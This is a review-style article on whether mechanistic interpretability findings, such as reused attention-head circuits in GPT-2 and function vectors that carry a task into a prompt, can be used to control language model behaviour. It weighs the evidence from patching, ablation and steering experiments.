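# Can interpretability findings be used to control what a model does? Cases of reused circuits and internal algorithms

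## Circuits, interventions and what counts as practical control

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour. Its main subject today is the language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers design the model's training but don't write its procedures by hand. The model learns them from data, and researchers then try to work out what they are, much as a programmer might study a compiled program without its source code.

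*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, and names more precise control as one of those goals. It is less clear whether such knowledge makes control possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that researchers may identify a mechanism, validate it with causal experiments, and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably. The best evidence comes from cases in which researchers tried to reuse, move, edit or switch off a known mechanism.

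### How a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a plain sum:

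stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the stream without erasing it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, apart from some rescaling along the way. A researcher can then ask what any single part contributed.

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. At every position, a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one. Vectors that point the same way score high. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head uses them to take a weighted average of the values. It then multiplies this average by a final matrix and adds the result to the stream. The queries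 and keys therefore determine which positions the head draws on for the information it carries in the values. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 144 heads in 12 layers, and researchers favour it because it is small enough to search exhaustively.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

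After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is always about seven times as probable. Researchers therefore often report a logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

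### Circuits and features

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with their connections, that carries out a particular behaviour. An ideal circuit would be necessary (the behaviour fails without it) and sufficient (the behaviour survives when everything else stops contributing). In practice, circuits fall short of this. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

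A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues note the same of attention heads. This makes both awkward units to work with, so many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's internal space that stands for a concept, and it usually involves many neurons at once.

One common way to find features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal values as a few active features. Its encoder turns an internal vector h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. Training minimises

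‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activity in z, weighted by λ. Each entry of z corresponds to one direction. People (or another model) label that direction by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the label is a guess about what it means. Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may have no causal role in the model, and one has to intervene on a feature to find out whether it does.

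### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or replacing it with a neutral value, such as its average over many texts. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and one attention head seems important. A researcher can set that head's output to zero, run the prompt again and check whether the logit of "Rome" falls.

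If it does fall, the reason can still be unclear. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the prompt is at once an English sentence, a statement of fact and a mention of a particular landmark. An ablation can cause the fall by disrupting how the model processes any of these.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the corresponding value from another run. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one value with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that value carries information about the landmark. What the experiment can find depends on which prompt supplies the saved values. If they come from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same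 procedure locates the parts of the model that carry information about the language.

The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying a value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original value was necessary. The two tests can disagree, for example when either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour.

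Path patching changes a single connection, so only one chosen receiver gets the patched value. In ordinary patching, the value affects everything downstream. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Corrupting "Peace" only on its way to the head changes nothing, but corrupting it only on its way to the neuron breaks the completion, so "Peace" matters as an input to the neuron and not to the head.

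### In-context learning and induction heads

Several of the best-studied mechanisms concern in-context learning, in which a model does a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a capable model answers "small" without being told to give opposites.

The simplest mechanism that researchers have proposed for this is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern by finding what followed the same token earlier. The usual notation is [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. Rai and colleagues give the example of a text that contains the name Dursley, which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When a second "D" comes up, two heads cooperate:

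1. A head in an early layer has already copied to each position some information about the token just before it. The stream at "urs" therefore records that "D" came first.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms a query at the second "D" that matches the key of any position with "D" before it. The match is "urs".
3. The head copies "urs" forward and raises its logit.

The rule works for any A and B, so researchers can test for it on random tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form just as the models abruptly get better at using context. They proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning. Their evidence was causal for small models without MLPs, where they ablated the heads, but mainly correlational for large models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024),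 in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, then ablated induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to near chance.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) cast doubt on that apparent confirmation in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by separating induction heads from function-vector heads. Researchers use function-vector heads to build a function vector, an internal vector that represents a task and can trigger it in another prompt. Heads that score high as one kind tend to score fairly high as the other, so an ablation aimed at induction heads can also remove function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation in 12 models but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then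 hurt few-shot accuracy (accuracy on tasks taught by a handful of examples) about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

Much of the disagreement came from the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads do matter more in most of the models. Architecture also matters. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found that models which duplicate or repeat their layers rely more on induction heads, including for few-shot tasks, though function-vector heads remain important.

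The episode is a warning about basing control on a mistaken account of a circuit. An engineer who used the earlier account to try to weaken few-shot learning in a large model would have targeted the wrong heads, and any success would have come from function-vector heads ablated along with them.

### Who is doing the reusing

People speak of "reusing" a mechanism in three senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

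A model may use one mechanism for several tasks. Olsson and colleagues saw attention heads that copy literal sequences also take part in much more abstract pattern matching. This reuse comes from how training organised the network and would exist even if nobody intervened.

Researchers can deliberately alter or activate a mechanism inside a model. In GPT-2, for instance, they improved performance on one task by intervening on attention heads that also serve another. Such experiments show that intervening on a mechanism can change the model's behavior, at least in the laboratory and on the chosen prompts.

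Relying on such an intervention in a working system, where it has to run on whatever users type, is far more demanding. Shared parts make a transplant (putting internal values or components from one task or model into another) more plausible, and a successful transplant makes a product more plausible, but each step needs its own evidence.

### Five questions to ask of an intervention

1. How large is the effect? A patch can move a logit difference a long way and leave the model's answer as it was. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Researchers often report the share of the gap recovered, which is (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), so that 1 means full restoration. A user would care more about how often the final answer is right.

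2. Must the experimenter know the right answer beforehand? The Louvre patch yields "Paris" because a person chose a prompt whose answer is Paris. It would be no help with a landmark whose location nobody in the room knew. A vector that a researcher computes once from solved examples and then applies to new questions is in a much better position.

3. What else changes? Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score: the size of the effect on the target behaviour, divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. A score near 1 means that the controls barely moved. It depends heavily on which controls somebody thought to include.

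4. How widely does it work? A patching result holds for the kind of prompts that went into it. Rewording the prompt is a cheap first check, and harder ones are new tasks, longer texts and other models. Barez and colleagues mention transfer between models as a common point of failure.

5. Does a baseline do as well? A baseline is a simpler way to get the same effect, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning (further training on examples). Barez and colleagues count missing baselines among the field's persistent faults. Many papers do compare their chosen components with random ones, as Yin and Steinhardt did. That comparison shows that the location matters. It leaves open whether one sentence of instruction would have worked just as well, and the same doubt hangs over steering, which means adding or subtracting a vector inside the model while it runs.

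### How an intervention can confirm an explanation and still be useless

An experiment on a mechanism tests whether a component carries certain information, and the conditions that make it convincing can also make it useless for anything else. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, for example, if a researcher corrupts the whole prompt and restores only the neuron's value, the model predicts "Prize" again. This is good evidence that the neuron belongs to the circuit. But the restored value came from a run in which the head and both words were intact, so the patch only supplies an answer the model had already computed in that run.

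Redundancy causes a different problem, because switching off a head can do little even when the explanation of it is correct. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave milk to" with "Mary", partly by using heads that copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate one of these "name mover" heads, backup heads that are normally inactive take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss.

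An effect measured in isolation may not hold once other parts change, as they will if an engineer edits several components together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally cannot establish whether it will hold. If replacing a head's output moves the logit difference by 0.5, the head might not still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. They tested this on the same GPT-2 small circuit by changing an earlier head that feeds a name mover while holding the name mover's own output fixed. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. The single measurement therefore carries over well for this pair of heads, though Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. Other pairs would need the same test before anyone relied on their single-site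 measurements.

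## Repairing one task with another task's circuit in GPT-2

In 2023 three researchers took a circuit that others had found a year earlier for one task and used it to correct GPT-2's mistakes on a different task. Accuracy on the second task rose from about 50% to about 94%. The method couldn't be used in practice, because the researchers had to know the wrong answers before they could intervene, but it is one of the better tests of whether knowledge of a circuit carries over to a new task.

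### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. A typical prompt begins "Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school" and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The correct next word is "Matthew", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

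They worked backwards from the output with path patching, taking the substitute values from sentences with three unrelated names. They began with the heads that directly affect the logit difference between the two names, then looked for the earlier heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads. The main steps, in the order in which the model carries them out, are these:

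1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "Robert". They attend to the first "Robert" and write its position into the residual stream. A pair of induction heads supplies the same information by another route, attending to the word just after the first "Robert".
2. Inhibition heads act at the final word, "to". They attend to the second "Robert", pick up the information about the repetition and write it into the stream at "to".
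3. Mover heads also act at "to". They form their queries from the stream there, and the inhibition signal makes those queries match "Robert" less well. Most of their attention to names therefore goes to "Matthew", and they copy whatever they attend to into the output.

The circuit finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one, which doesn't depend on the sentence being about giving or receiving. The inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and when Wang and colleagues separated the two signals, the position had the larger effect. A signal that amounts to "ignore the word in that position" could in principle work just as well on words that aren't names.

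When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone, with the model's other heads fixed at average values, it kept 87% of the logit difference. It did worse on a harder test, in which they searched for groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. For some groups the two differed by as much as 3.09 logits, compared with the model's whole logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit doesn't fully explain how the model does the task.

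Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should confuse it. When they inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" into prompts about John and Mary, the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting a remark about John, the name the circuit already suppresses, gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The prediction was right, though they concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

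### A second task with a similar circuit

A circuit found in one task is of limited interest if the model handles every other task differently. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the indirect object circuit in Colored Objects, a task with very different wording that they adapted from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests for language models. A prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. Each prompt begins with a solved example so that the model answers with a colour.

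GPT-2 small did too poorly on this task to be worth studying, so they moved to the larger GPT-2 Medium, where they first had to find the indirect object circuit again. It was much the same, with one notable difference in its "negative mover" heads, which lower the logit of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the logit of the right name, perhaps as a hedge. In GPT-2 Medium, one of them attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the logit of that wrong name, and it had a larger effect on the answer than any other head.

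On Colored Objects, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but it picked the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Path patching showed that the model uses a procedure close to the one for names. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. At the end of the prompt, "content-gatherer" heads attend to the second "pencil" and to the word "color", and pass on which object the question is about. Mover heads then attend to the colours and copy one of them.

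The content-gatherer heads take the place of the inhibition heads, but they direct the mover heads towards the right word instead of away from a wrong one. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, roughly chance. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

To measure the overlap, the researchers kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of each circuit. Of the resulting 32 heads, 25 (78%) belong to both circuits. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover head matter only for the names task, and three content-gatherer heads matter only for the colours task.

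The inhibition heads are also active on Colored Objects, but not usefully. They attend to all three colours in the question and to the answer of the solved example, with no preference for the wrong colours. Patching in their values from a different prompt slightly improved the model's answers. The negative mover head attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which usually means that a head is contributing little.

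### Redirecting four heads

If the inhibition and negative mover heads were getting a poor signal, a good one should make the colour circuit behave like the name circuit. To test this, Merullo and colleagues overrode the attention of these four heads at the last token of each prompt, splitting it evenly between the two wrong colours ("black" and "yellow" in the pencil example). They changed no weights and let the rest of the model run as usual.

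| Heads redirected | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new errors: every question the model had answered correctly before, it still answered correctly.

The gain from the negative mover head is weak evidence of a shared circuit, because that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to and pointing it at two wrong answers was bound to help. The inhibition heads are a better test because, according to Wang and colleagues, they work mainly by changing what the mover heads attend to. Merullo and colleagues therefore checked the mover heads, using only the 496 prompts that the model had originally got right. Attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. The mover heads' direct contribution to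 the right answer roughly tripled. Across the whole model, the heads whose contribution grew most tended to be those that path patching had already identified as movers (a rank correlation of 0.69). One inhibition head also lowers logits directly, but by too little to explain the improvement.

A prediction drawn from sentences about people also held for questions about pencils, including which later heads would change and in which direction. This supports a shared mechanism much more strongly than the 78% alone.

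However, this repair requires someone to specify which two colours are wrong. Since the model always picks one of three, anyone who can do that already knows the answer. Merullo and colleagues rightly call the interventions "ideal" and a proof of concept, because the experiment tests an explanation. A usable fix would have to identify the wrong colours from the prompt, which GPT-2 Medium is bad at. They suspect a problem of timing. The content-gatherer heads sit in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so information about which object the question concerns may not be complete when the inhibition heads use it.

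A year later, in *Talking Heads*, the same team (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied the mechanism in more detail. They split the weight matrices of GPT-2 small's inhibition heads into simpler parts, each of which can write along only one direction in the residual stream. For most of these heads, one or two parts carried nearly all of the signal to the mover heads. By scaling such a part up or down, the team could make a mover head avoid either the first or the second name in a sentence, whatever the names were.

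They then tried longer lists in a "laundry list" task, where the prompt names several objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and leaves the model to supply the missing one. By setting three of the inhibition parts to chosen values, they could steer a mover head to the first object, the last, or one in between. Each object had its own region in the three-dimensional space of these values. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and started to break up, which may partly explain why GPT-2 does badly on long lists. Choosing the best region for each prompt raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%, and brought accuracy on eight-object lists up to about the level the unaltered model reaches with four.

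The control is finer than in the colour experiment, and the explanation of the model's failures is more interesting. But the researchers again used the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so this version is no more usable than the first.

### When two tasks share components

Without an intervention like the one on colours, an overlap figure is hard to interpret, because the model may use some components for nearly every task. Merullo and colleagues partly addressed this by also examining two tasks that they expected to be different. In one, GPT-2 Medium completes a date range with a later year. Only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit also appear in the indirect object circuit, and 4 in the colour circuit. In the other, the model names a country's capital, and 4 of 16 components are common to all three tasks. An overlap of 78% is therefore well above what two arbitrary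 tasks would produce.

The two tasks share fewer important heads in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten most important heads for names and for colours, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads still acted as movers on both tasks, so the model may use the same procedure for both but carry it out with different heads. Repeating the repair in XL would therefore require finding the heads again, as it would in models from other developers. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models that use about a billion parameters at a time, and finds that both the heads behind the indirect object task and the kind of attention pattern that matters differ between models.

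In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used measurements to examine the worry about general-purpose components. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, the indirect object task and school science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and defined the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of those circuits. They then measured two properties.

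Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If it is low, the model uses different parts for different examples of the same task. Specificity is about damage to other tasks:

specificity gap = accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit − average accuracy it loses from ablating another task's circuit

A gap near zero means another task's circuit would have been just as good a target. Both measures were calculated for whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and for individual MLP neurons, using two automatic methods of finding circuits, EAP-IG and RelP. Both methods estimate the effects of patching without running every patch.

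| Parts of the circuit | Method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

So circuits made of whole components are stable but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons are specific but most of their neurons change from prompt to prompt. A smaller trial in one model gave nearly the same result for sparse autoencoder features as for neurons.

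Li and Subramani conclude that controlling a model through its circuits is not a precise intervention. That seems right for whole components, but the neuron results are a little more promising, at least for switching a task off. The few neurons that recur across prompts make up a tiny part of each prompt's circuit, yet ablating them hurt performance on their own task far more than on the others. The exception was the indirect object task, where ablating the neurons made no difference to accuracy.

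Li and Subramani point out that Merullo and colleagues did not separate components that carry a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This criticism is less damaging to the repair of Colored Objects than to studies that rely only on an overlap figure. The overlap in Li and Subramani's own circuits comes largely from MLP layers. In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads for names and colours, and they had their two dissimilar tasks for comparison.

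Such figures also depend on how researchers look for the circuit. Li and Subramani report overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56, while circuits found for the same task with EAP-IG and with RelP had an index of only 0.23. Two studies may therefore report different overlaps simply because they used different methods.

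One way around this is to choose heads on one task and test them on another without searching again. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested this in Pythia-410M, a small research model. They picked eight heads using prompts with long runs of repeated symbols, where changing the counts shifts the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then gave the model sixteen short reports in English, some supporting one state of an object (such as open) and some the opposite, and asked which state had more support. Ablating the eight heads cut accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers, so the heads matter for both kinds of prompt. But the experiment only made the model worse, and breaking a behaviour generally takes less understanding than improving it.

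Low overlap can mislead as well, because circuits with few parts in common may still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens, and searched for separate circuits for common and rare tokens. The circuits differed, but connections found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance in every model but the smallest. Repeating the search on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. Much of the apparent specialisation by token frequency came from the search, which has to choose among connections that do the same job.

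### Rewording the task

Any practical intervention would have to keep working when the prompt changes but the task stays the same, which is an easier test than moving to a new task. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, returned to the sentences that had led GPT-2 small to make mistakes, in which both names appear more than once. They compared the full model with the original 26-head circuit running alone. Mary is the right answer in each prompt, and a higher logit difference means a stronger preference for her name.

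| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| John twice, Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| John twice, Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| John twice, Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the full model on the second and third kinds of prompt, even though its procedure of suppressing repeated names should have failed there. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. They give everything outside it a fixed average value, including the connections through which the duplicate-token heads would have detected the second "Mary". Without those connections, the heads could detect only the repetition of "John", so the circuit suppressed "John" and got the answer right. In the full model, one of the main inhibition heads splits its attention between the two repeated names.

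They then searched for new circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads each time, with ten more connections for each extra "Mary". Between 85% and 92% of the connections were the same as in the original circuit. This is good evidence that the model reuses much of the same circuit when the wording changes. But the isolated circuit was most reliable on the prompts where the full model was least reliable, so predicting the model's behavior from its circuit is risky.

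Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) got less consistent results from a broader test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and searched for a circuit on each variant in up to three models. They then ran each circuit on the other variants of its task. Of 136 pairs, 43 worked in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. For the indirect object task, the counts were 3, 14 and 4, respectively.

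The many one-way results needn't conflict with what Nainani and colleagues found. A circuit with extra connections for a second "Mary" may also work for the simpler sentence, while the simpler circuit may lack connections needed for the longer one. Overlap did little to predict which pairs would work. The median Jaccard index for connections was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways, 0.55 for pairs that worked one way, and only slightly lower, at 0.45, for pairs that failed both ways.

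Overlap is more useful for predicting whether the model itself can handle a new format. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same sums in digits and in words. The median model got 87.4% right in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each model, the study measured the overlap between the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for sums in digits and the corresponding neurons for each language. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish (0.58). The correlation for Italian, 0.47, was not statistically significant with so few models.

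The overlaps were small, with an average Jaccard index of 0.145 for English and about half that for the other two languages. These values depend heavily on the cutoff used. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that models use for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. It finds that all three formats share a small core of highly ranked neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format.

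de Varda and colleagues could also make predictions about individual sums. When a sum in words hardly engaged the neurons for digits, the model almost always got it wrong. When it did engage them, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. Patching those neurons directly gave the same pattern, so it does not come from the approximation they used to find them. The measure needs no answer key, which is exactly what the repair of Colored Objects lacked, and it could serve as a warning that an answer is unreliable.

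However, the model's uncertainty about its next token is a simpler warning sign. De Varda and colleagues compared it with the circuit measure only in Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, uncertainty explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit measure did in English (11.9% against 11.0%), much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%), and nearly twice as much in Italian. The circuit measure added some information that uncertainty lacked, so a monitoring system might reasonably use both.

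## Function vectors, which carry a task to a prompt without examples

A researcher computes a function vector from solved examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and adds it to the residual stream while the model processes a new word with no examples in the prompt. The model then often answers with the opposite. Nobody has to know that answer beforehand, whereas the repair of Colored Objects only worked because somebody already knew which answers were wrong.

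Two teams found such vectors independently. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced them to a few attention heads. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, got a similar effect by copying the whole residual stream at one position, and called the copied vector a task vector. Later papers often use "function vector" and "task vector" interchangeably.

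### Building a vector for antonyms

Todd and colleagues did much of their work on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. They built the antonym vector like this:

1. They ran the model on 100 prompts, each with ten pairs of opposites and an eleventh word for the model to answer. For every head, they recorded what it added to the residual stream at the last token and averaged this over the prompts. The words vary from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common.
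2. They made other prompts in which they had shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might come with "short" and the pairs no longer demonstrated anything. They then replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured the change:

   effect of a head = P(right answer, with the head replaced) − P(right answer, without)

3. They averaged this effect over 18 tasks and kept the ten heads with the largest scores.
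4. They added up the antonym averages of those ten heads. The sum is the function vector.
5. They gave the model a single word, such as "big", and added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, after layer 9 of 28.

The ten heads stay the same for every task, so making a country-capital vector only requires averaging their outputs over prompts about countries and capitals.

With the antonym vector, GPT-J gave the right opposite 48.2% of the time. With the country-capital vector, it named the right capital 83.2% of the time. Selecting heads was worth the trouble, because adding the average of the whole residual stream had produced only 24.3% on antonyms. The results across six tasks were as follows:

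| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Ten examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Ten examples with shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only the questions that the model gets right when the prompt includes ten proper examples, so ordinary prompting with ten examples would score 100%.

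The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J continued with the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. But a model with the English-French vector sometimes continued in French after translating the one word it was supposed to translate.

Hendel and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They gave the model examples of a task followed by a dummy query, such as "plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after one of the middle layers. They then ran the model on the real query alone and replaced the residual stream at the same point with the saved vector. The saved vector could not depend on the real query, and the later layers could not attend to the examples. Across 18 tasks and seven models, inserting the vector kept about 80 to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy,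 compared with only 10 to 20% without it.

They also tried vectors that conflicted with the prompt. In one test, the prompt's examples changed verbs from the present to the past tense, while the patched vector came from examples that changed them to the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. This matters for control because an intervention would be much less useful if it worked only when the prompt didn't specify a task.

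### What the vector contains

A function vector might simply make a certain group of words more likely, such as the names of capitals. Todd and colleagues have a neat argument that this can't be the whole story. Suppose that adding a fixed vector a to the representation of "big" produced that of "small". The same vector would have to turn "small" back into "big":

big + a = small and small + a = big, so 2a = 0

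The vector would have to be zero. Later layers must therefore compute something that depends on the input word, and the function vector only triggers this computation. This fits the finding that adding a vector near the end of the network has almost no effect, because too few layers remain to do this computation.

A further test used substitute vectors that favour the same 100 words as the originals. Accuracy was only 4.8% with the substitute for antonyms but 58.1% with the one for capitals, so for some tasks much of a vector's effect comes from pushing the model towards likely answers.

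The words a vector favours are also a poor guide to what it does. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested vectors for 12 tasks on six newer models and found that even vectors with over 90% accuracy decoded into incoherent lists of words. Someone who found such a vector in a running system couldn't rely on this kind of decoding to identify its task.

### How the model assembles the task from examples

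Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced where function-vector heads get the task information they pass on. They studied five tasks in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, and cut connections between positions in the prompt by replacing the keys and values that one position reads from another with those from a prompt of random words.

The researchers first tested the simplest account, in which information moves from each example's input ("France") to its output ("Paris"), and then from all the outputs to the last token of the prompt. When they left only these connections intact, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on naming capital cities and on capitalising words.

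The missing connections were between examples. In the lower layers, each example's representation gains information from earlier examples, including the type of inputs and outputs. In the middle and upper layers, heads at the last token combine the examples. Bakalova and colleagues call these steps contextualising and aggregating. Circuits with both steps recovered at least 90% of the model's accuracy on ten-example prompts. The function-vector heads mostly belong to the aggregating step.

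Contextualising matters most when examples are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so as an example it fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model still got 95% right, but a circuit limited to the simple connections got 56%. Restoring a larger set of connections between examples raised this to about 90%. The correction comes from the unambiguous examples, whose representations change when ambiguous ones are present and then outweigh those of the ambiguous examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* similarly finds that each example contributes a small task signal, that the signals roughly add up, and that clearer examples get more weight.

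A model can pick up less from the examples than a person would expect. Bakalova and colleagues took prompts that match athletes with their sports and substituted information from examples that gave athletes the wrong sports. The model kept over 90% of its accuracy, so for this task it seems to learn from the examples only that the answer should be a sport. The same substitution made the model fail at the other four tasks.

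Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for the same process in sparse autoencoder features, mainly in Gemma-1 2B. Running a task vector straight through the autoencoder gave a clutter of mostly irrelevant features, partly because the vector is an average and doesn't resemble the individual states on which the autoencoder trained. They therefore searched for a small set of feature weights θ that rebuilds a working vector, by minimising

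prediction loss on prompts without examples + λ‖θ‖₁

where the second term penalises using many features. This cut the number of active features by about 70% without weakening the vector's effect. Two kinds of feature stood out in their analysis:

- Task-execution features are active just before the model carries out a task. In the phrase "hot and cold", an antonym feature is active on "and". In few-shot prompts, about 90% of these features' activation falls on the arrows between inputs and outputs.
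- Task-detection features are active where the text has just completed an instance of the task. About 97% of their activation falls on the outputs of the examples.

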